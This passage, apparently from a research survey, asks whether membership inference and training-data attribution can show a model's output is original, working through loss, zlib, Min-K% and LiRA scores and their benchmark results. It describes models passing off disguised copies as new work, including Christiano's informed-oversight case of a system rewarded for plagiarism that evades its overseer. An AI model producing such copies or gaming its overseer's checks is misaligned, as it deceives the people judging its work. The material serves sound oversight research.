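# Can membership inference and training-data attribution show that a model's output is original?

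## What an overseer would have to show

A language model writes by predicting how a text is likely to continue, and it learns to do this from a very large body of earlier writing. Anyone who receives a story, a proof or a program from a model may therefore reasonably wonder whose work it is. Membership inference tests use a model's behaviour to estimate whether a given text was in its training data. Training-data attribution methods score how much each training text contributed to a given output. Both are designed to find evidence that a text was used, but someone who wants to certify an output as original needs grounds for thinking that the model did *not* use a certain earlier work. It isn't obvious that either technique can provide them.

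In AI safety, the issue grew out of a puzzle about rewards that the researcher Paul Christiano raised in 2016 as the problem of informed oversight. Suppose an overseer (the person or system that judges or rewards a model's output) wants original art or stories and gives high scores to good ones. Taylor et al. (2016), who credit Christiano, describe a system that has trained on human novels and is supposed to write new ones, but could plagiarise instead. Crude rewriting might defeat a text search, although a reader with the two novels side by side would still spot the copy. The overseer has only the new novel and a library of possible sources, and doesn't know which book to compare it with.

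Being cleverer than the system doesn't close this gap. Copying takes one source, while detection, as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) points out, often means going through a much larger pool of texts. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit.)

In a study by Si and colleagues, experts rated research proposals by language models and by people, and judged the models' proposals more novel. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, instead told 13 experts to presume plagiarism and look for it in 50 machine-written research documents. On their scale, a 5 meant that the method mapped one-to-one onto one or two earlier papers, and a 4 meant that a significant part of it came from two or three earlier works without credit. After checking with the earlier papers' authors, Gupta and Pruthi confirmed seven documents at 5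 and five at 4, which is 24% of the total. The figure was 36% when they included claims they couldn't confirm because the authors were unreachable. The documents scored 5 had all passed an automatic plagiarism check.

All fifty documents were machine-generated, so there is no comparable rate for human proposals read with the same suspicion. But of the four proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples, one scored 5 and another 4. Documents of this kind pass for novel until someone who suspects copying searches the literature.

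Christiano suggested having the system produce a report along with the story. For a novel, the report could list the works that the story refers to or copies from, and training would reward an informative list even where it lowers the story's score. This relies on the system having that information, and a language model may well not have it. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) uses the term "automated plagiarism" for misattribution that arises in generation itself, whatever the user intends. The paper presents the extension of this from wording to ideas and proofs as an expectation and does not measure it. If that expectation is even partly right, the copier in Christiano's example can't name its source any better than the overseer can, and the overseer has to reconstruct the history of the output from outside.

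### How a text gets into a model

To see why the model keeps no list of its sources, it helps to go through the training. A preliminary program cuts all text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The model itself is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its *weights*. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. For a text of tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and weights $\theta$, the *loss* is

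$$L(x;\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

or, in words, the model's average surprise at the tokens that actually came. If the model gave each actual token a probability of one half, the loss is about 0.69 (with natural logarithms). If it gave each of them one in a hundred, the loss is about 4.6. A low loss means that the model treats the text as likely.

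Training lowers the loss by small corrections. The training program takes a batch of texts, computes the loss on them, and works out for every weight in which direction a small change would raise the loss, and how steeply. The list of all these directions and slopes is the *gradient*, and a gradient step moves the weights a little way against it, so that the loss falls:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L$$

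where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets how far. Then comes the next batch. One full pass through the collection is an *epoch*. Developers of large models often make only about one pass over most of their text, but popular passages turn up in many documents and so come round many times within a single epoch.

Training on a text changes the same weights that all the other texts change, and later steps change them again, so no part of a finished weight can be traced to a particular book. A model can still recite a passage word for word if training has made each successive token probable enough, which is more likely when the passage is repeated in the training data. Most disputes about originality will involve cases between verbatim recitation and no influence at all, where a text has shifted some probabilities a little.

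After this first phase, developers usually train the model further on sample conversations and on rewards from human raters or automatic checks. Christiano's example belongs to this later phase. If a rater gives a high score to a disguised copy, the next update makes disguised copies more likely.

A language model writes by computing a probability for each possible next token. A program selects one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The selection usually involves chance, so the same request can produce different stories. Whether a model "would have" written a certain story is therefore a matter of probability, even before considering the story's sources.

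### Routes from a source to an output

The *candidate source* is the specific earlier work, here a novel, that an overseer suspects the output came from. The simplest way it could have influenced the output is through training, if the novel was in the training data and the gradient steps on its text made the model more likely to produce something like it. A text in the training data is usually called a *member*, and one that wasn't there is a *non-member*.

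A model can also learn the novel's content indirectly. A plot summary contains the plot, a translation preserves nearly everything except the words, and text by another language model trained on the novel can reproduce parts of it. Similarly, a copy of a program with renamed variables preserves the program's structure. An overseer who shows that the novel itself was absent from the training data has not ruled out these indirect sources. For famous works, where the commentary is longer than the book, I would guess that they may account for most of the model's exposure to the work.

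The last way a source can reach the model is through its input while it is writing. A user may paste the source into the prompt, a retrieval system may fetch passages from it, or a model with a browser may open the page. To check for this, an overseer needs the logs more than the weights. With complete logs of prompts, fetched documents and visited pages, the overseer can establish whether the source was in the model's input. No statistical test can establish the same for the training data.

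The evidence an overseer needs depends on how other people's ideas may have reached the model, as a current dispute shows. In September 2026 OpenAI published a claimed solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem themselves, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies it. In ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, a Czech report that draws on the New York Times, Buckmaster suggests that mathematicians who use such models may have unknowingly supplied information that let the AI finish before them. Access logs could show whether somebody opened files, but not whether users' conversations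 had gone into a training set. Someone with access to the training data would have to check that.

### Four questions

"Did the model copy this?" runs together at least four questions:

1. Was the source in the data?
2. Does the output resemble the source?
3. Did the source cause the resemblance?
4. Would the output have appeared without the source?

Whether a work was in the training data, whether it influenced an output, and whether the output resembles it are questions that can have different answers. A novel can be in the training data and have almost no influence on a given story. A story can resemble the novel because both retell the same folk tale, and two programs can match line for line because there is only one sensible way to sort a short list.

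Gupta and Pruthi's experts answered the question about resemblance. They considered only papers from before April 2024, the training cutoff of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote most of the proposals, so the model could have trained on the papers they found. A one-to-one match of methods also makes coincidence hard to believe. But the study didn't trace what caused the matches. They could have come from the model's training or from the related papers that the program retrieved before writing the new proposals.

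Cause and counterfactual are the pair that people most easily confuse. Take a famous line from a novel that a thousand web pages quote. The novel's own text helped to make the line likely, so it is among the causes. Delete the novel from the data, train again, and the model still writes the line, because of the thousand pages. "It would have appeared anyway" is then true of the file and no defence of the output, which is as derivative as before. For the counterfactual to say anything about originality, the removal has to take in the quotations, summaries and translations too. If the output still appears after that, the overseer has good evidence of independent creation. (The criterion of near access-freeness builds on such a comparison with a model that never saw the work.)

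The influence of a training text is also a matter of degree. When a model samples its output at random, removing the novel from the training data might cut the probability of a given paragraph by a tenth or by a factor of a million. Nobody would call the paragraph a copy if the drop were a tenth, but most people would if it were a factor of a million. The overseer has to choose a threshold between the two, and the mathematics doesn't determine what it should be.

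### Originality and novelty

Copyright law has a distinction that helps. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc* (1991), a case about telephone directories, Justice O'Connor imagined two poets who know nothing of each other and happen to write the same poem. Neither poem is novel. Both are original, because neither poet copied. Originality in this sense is a fact about how a work came about, and novelty a fact about what else exists. (Copyright also demands a minimum of creativity, which matters less to an overseer who is worried about copying.)

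The example works because it assumes that the poets don't know each other's work. An overseer can't assume that a model trained on much of the public web had no exposure to a published poem.

There are real cases in mathematics. Paul Erdős left hundreds of conjectures, and a public website tracks which are open. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that mathematicians have spent a fair amount of effort on problems that already had known solutions, and that GPT-5 helped find published solutions to ten problems that the site hadn't marked as solved. A mathematician who proves such a result without knowing about the earlier paper is in the same position as the second poet.

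Finding an earlier version of a result is harder to interpret when a model produced the result. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that Erdős problem 397, one of several that AI systems proved around January 2026, turned out to be a problem from the 2012 Chinese team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The result was therefore not new, but we still don't know whether the model had trained on a solution to the contest problem or worked the proof out. Contest solutions do circulate online.

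Mathematicians' records are also mostly about novelty. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a community register of AI work on these problems. By the lower of its two counts, it has 57 entries where the AI worked largely alone and nobody has identified comparable literature, and 24 where somebody identified such literature afterwards. The survey also reports a screening of 700 conjectures labelled "open", in which the investigators classed 13 as addressed. Five of these looked like new solutions by the AI, and eight already had solutions in the literature. These numbers are a good reason to search the literature before announcing a result, but finding an earlier solution doesn't show whether the AI copied it or reached it independently.

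Novelty rules out copying only in the respect in which the work is new. A disguised copy of a novel has new sentences and an old plot, and Gupta and Pruthi's worst cases had new wording and old methods. So the overseer needs to say what might have been copied (words, plot, method, the structure of a proof) before "novelty" or "copying" means much.

### Use and non-use

Rural, the telephone company in the *Feist* case, had planted fictitious subscribers in its directory to catch copyists. Feist's directory of 46,878 listings contained 1,309 that were identical to Rural's, and four of those were the fictitious ones. The other 1,305 are weaker evidence, because an honest compiler who went from door to door would have written down the same names and numbers. Nobody finds an invented subscriber by going from door to door. (Feist won all the same, since the Court held that the listings were facts,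 which owe their origin to no author.)

Suppose Feist's staff, who did check the listings they took, had found and removed all four fictitious ones. Feist would have copied just as much, but the planted entries would not have revealed it. Finding a planted entry is close to proof of use, but not finding one is weak evidence of non-use unless we know how often copyists remove them.

Computer science has a sharper form of this asymmetry. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an explanatory page on Christiano's problem, describes an overseer who wants strings that a certain one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, does *not* produce from any short input beginning with 111. Anyone who has an input that produces a bad string can expose it by running the function. A comment on the page observes that in cases like this there is a short proof that something is bad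 and none that it is good. Plagiarism looks much the same, because producing the earlier novel nearly settles the argument, but no document can show that there was no earlier source.

An overseer can sometimes prove that a model didn't use a particular source. If a novel first appeared after the training data cutoff, and the overseer can confirm from the logs that it never came in through the prompt or a browser, then the model didn't use it, unless drafts or excerpts had appeared earlier. This is strong evidence and needs no statistics. But it isn't available for most candidate sources, because they are older than the model and were on the web.

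The remaining evidence is a search that finds no source, and its strength depends on how likely the search was to find a source if one existed. For example, a forum participant called KoishiChan looked for an earlier solution to Erdős problem 728 and found none. That failure is stronger evidence because KoishiChan had often located earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved. Even so, *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) concedes that earlier literature may exist, a possibility it calls "impossible to disprove". For automatic tools, the corresponding measure is the *miss rate*, the share of real members that a test wrongly classifies as non-members.

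It is harder to show that an output is "not derived from any source" than that it is "not derived from this source". Taken literally, the wider claim is false of every language model, since all its outputs depend on its training text. A usable version is that no single work, or small group of works, accounts for the output, which is roughly what Gupta and Pruthi's scale measures. To show this, the overseer has to test every work in the collection. A test that wrongly flags one document in a thousand would wrongly flag a million in a collection of a billion. Setting the threshold high enough to avoid this means missing more of the real sources. The narrower claim is more tractable and suits a case where an author comes forward and names a book, but in Christiano's example nobody comes forward.

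### What the overseer can get at

Which of these questions an overseer can even begin to answer depends on access.

| The overseer has | Tools this allows | What they bear on |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Comparing the output with a candidate source; prompting the model with the source's opening lines to see whether it continues them | Resemblance; membership, if the model recites |
| Token probabilities | Membership inference from the loss | Membership |
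| Weights | Gradients and internal activity; together with the training data, influence functions | Cause |
| Training data | Search for shared n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens); keyword ranking | Membership and resemblance |
| Ability to retrain | Reference models, trained with or without a given text; measuring the leave-one-out effect | Membership and the counterfactual |
| Logs of prompts, retrieval and browsing | Reading them | Whether the source was in the model's input |

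An influence function estimates, without retraining, how a model's output would change if a training example had slightly less weight. The leave-one-out effect is the actual change in the output after someone removes the example and retrains the model. Influence functions take less compute than retraining, but their estimates may not match the leave-one-out effect.

The rows don't build on one another. An overseer who has only the training data can search it for a passage but can't compute an influence score, which also requires the model's weights. An outsider with neither can train smaller, similar models and study how membership shows up in them, assuming the large model behaves similarly.

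An outside overseer of a commercial model typically has the outputs and perhaps some token probabilities, which are enough to study resemblance and guess at membership. The developer can in principle have every row, though fully retraining one of the largest models to settle a single disputed paragraph would be far too expensive. Christiano's overseer sits inside the training process and might have the developer's access, but any test it uses as a reward is one the model trains against.

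## Membership tests that use only the model itself

An overseer who has a candidate source and can read a model's token probabilities can try to answer the first of the four questions, whether the source was in the training data. The overseer runs the source (not the disputed output) through the model once, turns the probabilities into a single score, and compares that score with a threshold. This takes little computation and requires no training data, no access to the weights and no second model. Researchers usually call such tests "attacks" because they first studied them as a threat to privacy. For example, someone who can tell that a hospital record was in a training set has learned something about the patient.

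### Four scores for one sentence

Take the invented sentence "The old lighthouse keeper taught his geese to play chess". To keep the arithmetic short, treat each word as one token, and suppose that a model gives the words these probabilities:

| Token | The | old | lighthouse | keeper | taught | his | geese | to | play | chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
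| Surprise (−log p) | 2.30 | 3.91 | 5.30 | 0.69 | 6.21 | 1.61 | 9.21 | 0.69 | 3.00 | 3.91 |

The oldest test uses the loss $L(x;\theta)$, the average of the bottom row, which here is 3.68. The overseer calls the text a member if its loss is below some threshold $\tau$. Since training lowers the loss on the texts it uses, members should have lower losses than if the model had not trained on them. But that baseline loss differs between texts. A bland sentence such as "He said that he would be home in time for dinner" might have a loss of 2 in a model that never trained on it, simply because people often write similar sentences.

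The other three tests try to correct for this. One divides the loss by the size of the text after compression with zlib, a common program that shortens files by replacing repeated strings with short references:

$$f_{\text{zlib}}(x) = \frac{L(x;\theta)}{\text{zlib}(x)}$$

If the sentence compresses to 60 bytes, its score is 3.68/60, or about 0.061, and again a low score points to membership. A repetitive text gets a low loss even if the model hasn't memorised it, but it also compresses to few bytes, and dividing by that small number raises its score. Since the loss is an average and the compressed size is a total, long texts get lower scores than short ones, so the overseer should only compare texts of similar length.

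Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed looking only at the words that surprise the model most. Their test, Min-K%, takes the set $S$ of the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and averages their log-probabilities:

$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t\in S}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

With k at 20, the value that worked best in their trials, $S$ holds two of the ten tokens, "geese" and "taught", and the score is −7.71. A score nearer zero suggests membership. The hypothesis is that an unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probability, and that training on the text raises those probabilities. If training on the sentence had raised the probability of "geese" to one in a hundred and changed nothing else, the loss would have dropped from 3.68 to 3.22, about an eighth.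 The Min-K% score would have moved from −7.71 to −5.76, a quarter of the way to zero.

Min-K% still has trouble with bland text. As *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out, it tends to classify unseen text as a member if the text consists of common words, since there are no outliers to find. Min-K%++ is a refinement that compares each token with the alternatives the model was considering at that point. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) gives its score for a single token as

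$$\frac{\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \mu_{x_{<t}}}{\sigma_{x_{<t}}}$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text so far, $\mu$ is the log-probability that a token drawn from the model's own prediction would have on average, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. The test then averages the lowest k% of these scores. After "taught his", the model might expect "son" or "daughter", with $\mu = -4$ and $\sigma = 2$, so that "geese" scores (−9.21 + 4)/2, or −2.6. After "keeper", many verbs are possible and all of them are fairly unlikely. With $\mu = -5$ and $\sigma = 1.5$, "taught" scores only −0.8. If those are the two lowest, the sentence gets −1.7. The correction has a price, because it needs the model's probabilities for its whole vocabulary at every position, and closed models don't usually provide them.

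### From scores to ROC curves

An overseer can't interpret a score of 3.68 or −7.71 without knowing what members and non-members usually score, so researchers try the tests on texts whose status they know. Suppose three members have losses of 2.1, 2.9 and 3.4, and three non-members have losses of 2.5, 3.6 and 3.9. If the test flags texts with losses below 3.0, it catches two of the three members and wrongly flags one non-member. Raising the threshold to 3.5 catches all three members and still wrongly flags only that non-member. Lowering it to 2.3 avoids wrongly flagging any non-members but catches only one member.

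The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random member gets a more member-like score than a random non-member. In the example, the member has the lower loss in seven of the nine pairs of a member and a non-member, so the AUC is 0.78, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

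An AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. A test could identify a handful of members with near certainty, be useless for the rest, and have an AUC close to 0.5. Many researchers therefore also report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1% or 5%, where a guesser would score 1% or 5%. That suits somebody who wants to accuse. (For clearing a text, the miss rate matters more.)

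All of this assumes that the members and non-members in the trial differ only in membership. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where they don't. If every training document began with the same phrase about a quick brown fox, a test could tell members from non-members almost perfectly by looking for that phrase, without measuring anything about the model.

### Early success, and tests that ignore the model

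In one of the first benchmarks, members and non-members differed in date as well as in membership. Shi and colleagues built WikiMIA from Wikipedia pages about events. The 394 non-members were pages created after the start of 2023, which models of the time couldn't have trained on. The 394 members were pages from before 2017, which most of those models probably had trained on. Averaged over five models, Min-K% reached an AUC of 0.72 and the plain loss reached 0.67. Both AUCs rose with model size and text length.

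Min-K% did even better on books. Shi and colleagues compared snippets from 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorised with snippets from 50 books first published in 2023, and Min-K% separated the two sets with an AUC of 0.88 on GPT-3. They then applied the best threshold to 100 copyrighted books from Books3, a collection that circulated as training data. For nearly 90 of the 100 books, the test classified more than half of the snippets as members.

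Pages from before 2017 differ from pages from 2023 in the people and years they mention, as well as in membership. This result is therefore less encouraging than it looks for an author who suspects that a model was trained on her novel.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr measured how much this matters in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) by building "blind" tests, which never consult the model. Their simplest test for WikiMIA extracts every date from a text and labels the text a member if none is from 2023 or later. At a false positive rate of 5%, this finds 52.3% of the members, while the best published attack, Min-K%++, finds 43.2%. They also trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a text but not their order, on 80% of the dataset, and it found 94.7% of the members in the rest.

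So a test with full access to the model's probabilities did far worse than a word list. The attacks may detect more than dates, but nobody can tell from WikiMIA whether they do. The books have the same problem, since a bag-of-words classifier reached an AUC of 0.914 on them. It still reached 0.803 when Das and colleagues put different authors in the training and test sets, so that it couldn't rely on characters' names. Shi and colleagues set the threshold they applied to Books3 by comparing older books with books from 2023, so it may well flag an older book that GPT-3 never trained on. The figure of nearly 90 books is therefore weak evidence about any particular book.

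Narrowing the gap in dates between members and non-members helps less than one might expect. Das and colleagues studied a dataset of scientific preprints with members from February 2023 and non-members from March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times more likely to contain "GPT-4" or a term from the template of a conference whose deadline fell that month. A test that looked only for a few words typical of February found 2.7% of the members at a false positive rate of 1%, slightly more than the 2.5% found by the best attack that used a model. Blind tests like this one, which do not use the model, beat the best reported result on each of eight datasets of text and images.

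Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, came to the same view using a bag-of-words classifier on six datasets, which more than ten papers had used. They also counted at least ten new attacks in 2024 alone. *Gap-K%* (2026) proposes another score and still evaluates it on WikiMIA, though it also uses MIMIR, a benchmark with a sounder design.

### Near chance on matched data

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) introduced MIMIR in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*. They tested Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. The Pile has separate training and test portions, so they could take members from the first and non-members from the second, with no difference in dates. They tried five attacks on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters.

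No attack on any model reached an AUC of 0.6, except on code from GitHub, where zlib reached 0.690 on the largest model. For the same model and a sample of the whole Pile, the loss scored 0.513, zlib 0.515 and Min-K% 0.521. An attack that also uses a second model scored slightly higher, at 0.558. When the researchers reintroduced the difference in dates by taking the non-members from Wikipedia articles written after August 2023, the AUC of Min-K% on Wikipedia text rose from 0.517 to 0.719, almost exactly the average that Shi and colleagues had reported.

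Duan and colleagues offer two causes for the weak results. The first is that pretraining, the long first phase of training, goes through an enormous amount of text about once, so a single document leaves little trace. They found that attacks on snapshots of Pythia models generally worked best early in training, when the models had processed little text, and then got steadily worse. They also tested another family of models, whose developers had repeated the same data for different numbers of epochs, and found that the AUC rose with each repetition.

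The second cause is that the border between members and non-members is fuzzy. People quote each other, reuse licences and boilerplate, and describe the same facts in the same phrases. In the Wikipedia part of the Pile, the average non-member shares 32.5% of its 7-grams with some training document, and in the GitHub part, 76.9%. These texts count as non-members even though the model has trained on much of what they contain.

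To see how much this overlap matters, Duan and colleagues kept only non-members that shared at most 20% of their 7-grams with the training data. The AUC of the loss test on Wikipedia rose from 0.516 to 0.666, and that of the zlib test on GitHub rose from 0.690 to 0.908. They warn that this isn't a better benchmark, since choosing the non-members least like the training data creates a new difference between the two groups. But the results show that a test's measured success depends strongly on how non-members are defined.

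Their last experiment is probably the most relevant for an overseer who worries about disguised copies. They edited member texts slightly and set a threshold at which 10% of real non-members would be flagged. After they replaced 5% of the tokens with words of similar meaning, the loss test flagged only 2.5% of the edited scientific papers and 2.3% of the edited Wikipedia texts, so it flagged edited members less often than texts that had never been in the data. With random replacements, it flagged none, even when only one token had changed. The average loss alone doesn't easily explain that result, since one odd token in a text of about 200 words should move the loss by well under a tenth, so the result for words of similar meaning is safer to rely on. Both results fit the fact that the loss measures familiarity with a particular wording, much of which a low-probability substitute word hides.

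Shi and colleagues reported that Min-K% worked nearly as well on ChatGPT paraphrases as on the originals, with AUCs at most 0.02 lower. But they measured this on WikiMIA. A paraphrase of a page about a 2014 event is still about a 2014 event, so a test that detected dates rather than membership would work on the paraphrase too.

### Before and after a checkpoint

Even MIMIR's members and non-members differ somewhat, because its builders removed near-copies by deleting only non-members that overlapped heavily with the training data. Wang and colleagues found a neater way to get matched groups. The developers of some open models publish the exact order of the training data, along with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Since the developers shuffle the data first, the texts used just before and just after a checkpoint are random draws from the same pool. At that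 checkpoint, only the earlier texts are members.

For Pythia, they used the checkpoint at step 97,000, near the end of the first epoch. They tested 1,000 member texts from all the steps before it and 1,000 non-member texts from the 1,500 steps after it. They first ran four blind classifiers, which got AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505, as expected if the two groups match. Across five models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the loss attack then scored between 0.506 and 0.513, zlib 0.499 or 0.500, Min-K% between 0.489 and 0.502, and Min-K%++ between 0.489 and 0.499. None was significantly above 0.5. On OLMo 7B, another open model, the best of five attacks reached 0.521, which is also within the range of chance.

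These results don't rule out a faint signal. With standard errors of about 0.013, an experiment of this size can't reliably distinguish an AUC of 0.52 from 0.50, so the averages that Duan and colleagues found for the whole Pile would look like chance here. A signal that faint could help someone who pools thousands of documents, but it would hardly help an overseer with one novel. Wang and colleagues also note that their sample mixes many kinds of text, so the tests may still work on some parts of it, such as the code from GitHub. And they didn't run the compute-intensive attacks that train many reference models for comparison, which do better.

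### Later stages of training

The most recent benchmark, *OLMo-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, October 2026), covers more than pretraining. It tested 18 attacks on the OLMo 2 models, which have between 1 and 32 billion parameters and whose developers have published the data for every training stage. Mid-training, which uses a smaller selection of better text, comes between pretraining and post-training, the later training on conversations and rewards.

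To make members and non-members comparable, the researchers drew non-members from the same sources as the training data and kept only those that shared less than 20% of their 13-grams with it. They then looked for a set of members with a similar vocabulary and, where dates were available, the same date range. Where OLMo's developers had filtered a source for quality, the researchers took members from just above the cutoff and non-members from just below it. A bag-of-words classifier scored within 0.02 of chance at telling the two groups apart on every kind of text.

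Zlib, one of the oldest and simplest tests, had the best average AUC, 0.68. One of the three attacks that learn from labelled examples matched it, but fell to 0.61 when its examples came from different kinds of text than the text being tested. The table shows how the four tests from the beginning of this section performed on all the benchmarks.

| Test | WikiMIA (dates differ), average of five models | Pile, training against test portion, Pythia 12B | Pile, before against after a checkpoint, Pythia 2.8B | OLMo 2, pretraining | OLMo 2, mid-training | OLMo 2, post-training |
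|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.67 | 0.513 | 0.506 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| zlib | 0.65 | 0.515 | 0.499 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Min-K% | 0.72 | 0.521 | 0.489 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Min-K%++ | – | – | 0.489 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Shi, Xiang and colleagues traced the high numbers for mid-training to purpose-built maths sets rather than to the timing of the stage, which might matter because the model has had less time to forget. Mid-training includes GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and post-training includes a version of GSM8K and part of another purpose-built maths set. Among the attacks that worked at all (an overall AUC of at least 0.60), the average AUC was 0.86 on these three sets and 0.59 on everything else. Without them, the averages for the three stages were 0.57, 0.61 and 0.55.

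Nobody has yet given a tested explanation for the high scores. The subject matter alone doesn't explain them, since web pages about maths scored 0.57 and forum questions about maths 0.61. Repetition apparently doesn't either, since the benchmark's web pages occurred nine times each on average in the training data and scored 0.62, while problems from the second maths set occurred 1.5 times and scored 0.74. Repetition may still explain more than this comparison suggests, at least for GSM8K, because the same training problems went into both mid-training and post-training. Length doesn't explain the scores either, since the GSM8K texts average only about 200 tokens and the web pages about 1,400. The five best attacks also reached AUCs of 0.95 to 1.00 on GSM8K with the newer OLMo 3 models, so the finding generalises to some extent.

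Bigger models were somewhat easier to test, but the improvement levelled off. The average AUC of the attacks that need no labelled examples was 0.56 for the smallest model, 0.60 at 13 billion parameters and 0.61 at 32 billion.

The researchers also built a deliberately mismatched version of the benchmark, with the same non-members but with members drawn at random from the training data. The mismatch changed AUCs by as much as 0.42. On web pages about maths, it raised the AUC of the loss by 0.29 and lowered that of zlib by 0.31. An overseer who wants to test a particular novel faces much the same problem, because setting a threshold requires novels that were certainly not in the training data, and the obvious choices are those published after the cutoff.

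### Why the two benchmarks disagree, and where the tests work

Wang and colleagues found nothing above chance, and a few months later Shi, Xiang and colleagues found averages of up to 0.68. Most of the gap comes from differences in what the two groups tested. The checkpoint design covers only pretraining. In the OLMo 2 results for pretraining alone, the best of the four simple tests reaches 0.59. The maths sets account for much of the rest of the average.

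A difference between 0.50 and 0.59 remains, and the choice of non-members probably explains part of it. In the checkpoint design, a non-member is whatever came next in the shuffled data, including texts full of passages that the model had already met elsewhere. The OLMo 2 benchmark excludes such texts from its non-members, but it doesn't exclude members whose passages also appear in many other documents. Duan and colleagues had shown that this kind of filter raises the AUC by itself. A bag-of-words check wouldn't detect the filter's effect, because it uses only the vocabulary of a text. The web pages that occurred nine times each probably also contribute to the difference, since Wang and colleagues used models trained on deduplicated data.

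The right choice of non-members depends on what the overseer wants to know. The checkpoint design is suited to finding out whether the model trained on this exact document, and with it the tests perform close to chance on ordinary pretraining text. If the overseer wants to know whether the model trained on the document or on anything that shares much wording with it, the filtered non-members are more appropriate, and the tests do a little better. The second question is usually more relevant to originality, because a model can copy a passage from a quotation as easily as from the book.

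"Near chance" is thus a fair description of results for prose and scientific papers that appeared about once in a model's pretraining data. In the OLMo 2 benchmark, even the attacks that worked on other data scored exactly 0.50 on academic papers. The description is too pessimistic for code and plainly wrong for purpose-built maths problems. The advantage over chance on code is uneven. The zlib attack scored 0.69 on GitHub code with the largest Pythia model, while the working attacks averaged 0.59 on Python and 0.64 on Java with OLMo 2.

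These results are relevant to the Erdős problem that turned out to be an old question from a Chinese selection test. If the model was trained on a solution from a purpose-built set of competition problems, a zlib score might well reveal it. This assumes that the results for school problems also hold for harder ones, and that the developer lets somebody see the token probabilities. If the solution was only in a forum thread, the best guess from these numbers is an AUC of about 0.61.

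## Membership tests that train comparison models

The tests that take little compute, most of which scored near chance on matched data, can only estimate how much of a text's loss is due to its wording. An overseer who can train reference models, some with the text and some without, can measure this by comparing their losses. The best-known test of this kind is the Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, which *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) describes as the main benchmark for newer methods.

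### The likelihood ratio

Training involves chance. The initial weights are random and a program shuffles the texts, so two models with the same training data give slightly different losses to the same sentence. LiRA, which *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) introduced, allows for this variation in four steps:

1. Train many reference models on random samples of similar data, about half of them with the text and half without.
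2. Run the text through every reference model and record the losses.
3. Fit a normal distribution (a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$) to the losses from the models that trained on the text, and another to the losses from the models that didn't.
4. Run the text through the model under test, and divide the height of the first curve at that loss by the height of the second.

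For a text $x$ and a tested model with weights $\theta$, the score is

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{\mathcal{N}\big(L(x;\theta);\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2\big)}{\mathcal{N}\big(L(x;\theta);\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2\big)}$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of the bell curve. A ratio above 1 points to membership.

The sentence about the lighthouse keeper and his geese had a loss of 3.68. Suppose its losses average 3.70 in the reference models that trained on it and 3.80 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in both groups. At 3.68, the curve for the models that trained on it has a height of 3.91 and the curve for the others has a height of 1.94, so the ratio is about 2. The bland sentence about dinner had a loss of 2. If its losses average 1.95 with training and 2.00 without, with the same spread, its ratio is 0.88. A single loss threshold between 2 and 3.68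 would have flagged the bland sentence and cleared the lighthouse sentence. LiRA reverses both results because it compares each text's loss only with the reference models' losses on the same text. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) attributes a large improvement over the early tests to this per-text calibration.

A ratio of 2 is still modest evidence. If the overseer initially put the probability that the sentence was a member at 50%, it rises to about 67%, but from 10% it rises only to about 18%. Jebreel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, criticise earlier evaluations for assuming that half of all texts are members, when members are usually a small fraction of the population.

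Offline LiRA, a version of the test that takes less compute, uses only the models that did not train on the text. It computes how often such a model would have a loss as low as the one observed. The lighthouse sentence's loss is 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, which gives about 12%. A laboratory can train these models before anyone names a candidate source, whereas the full version also needs models trained on that source.

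### Four thousand small models

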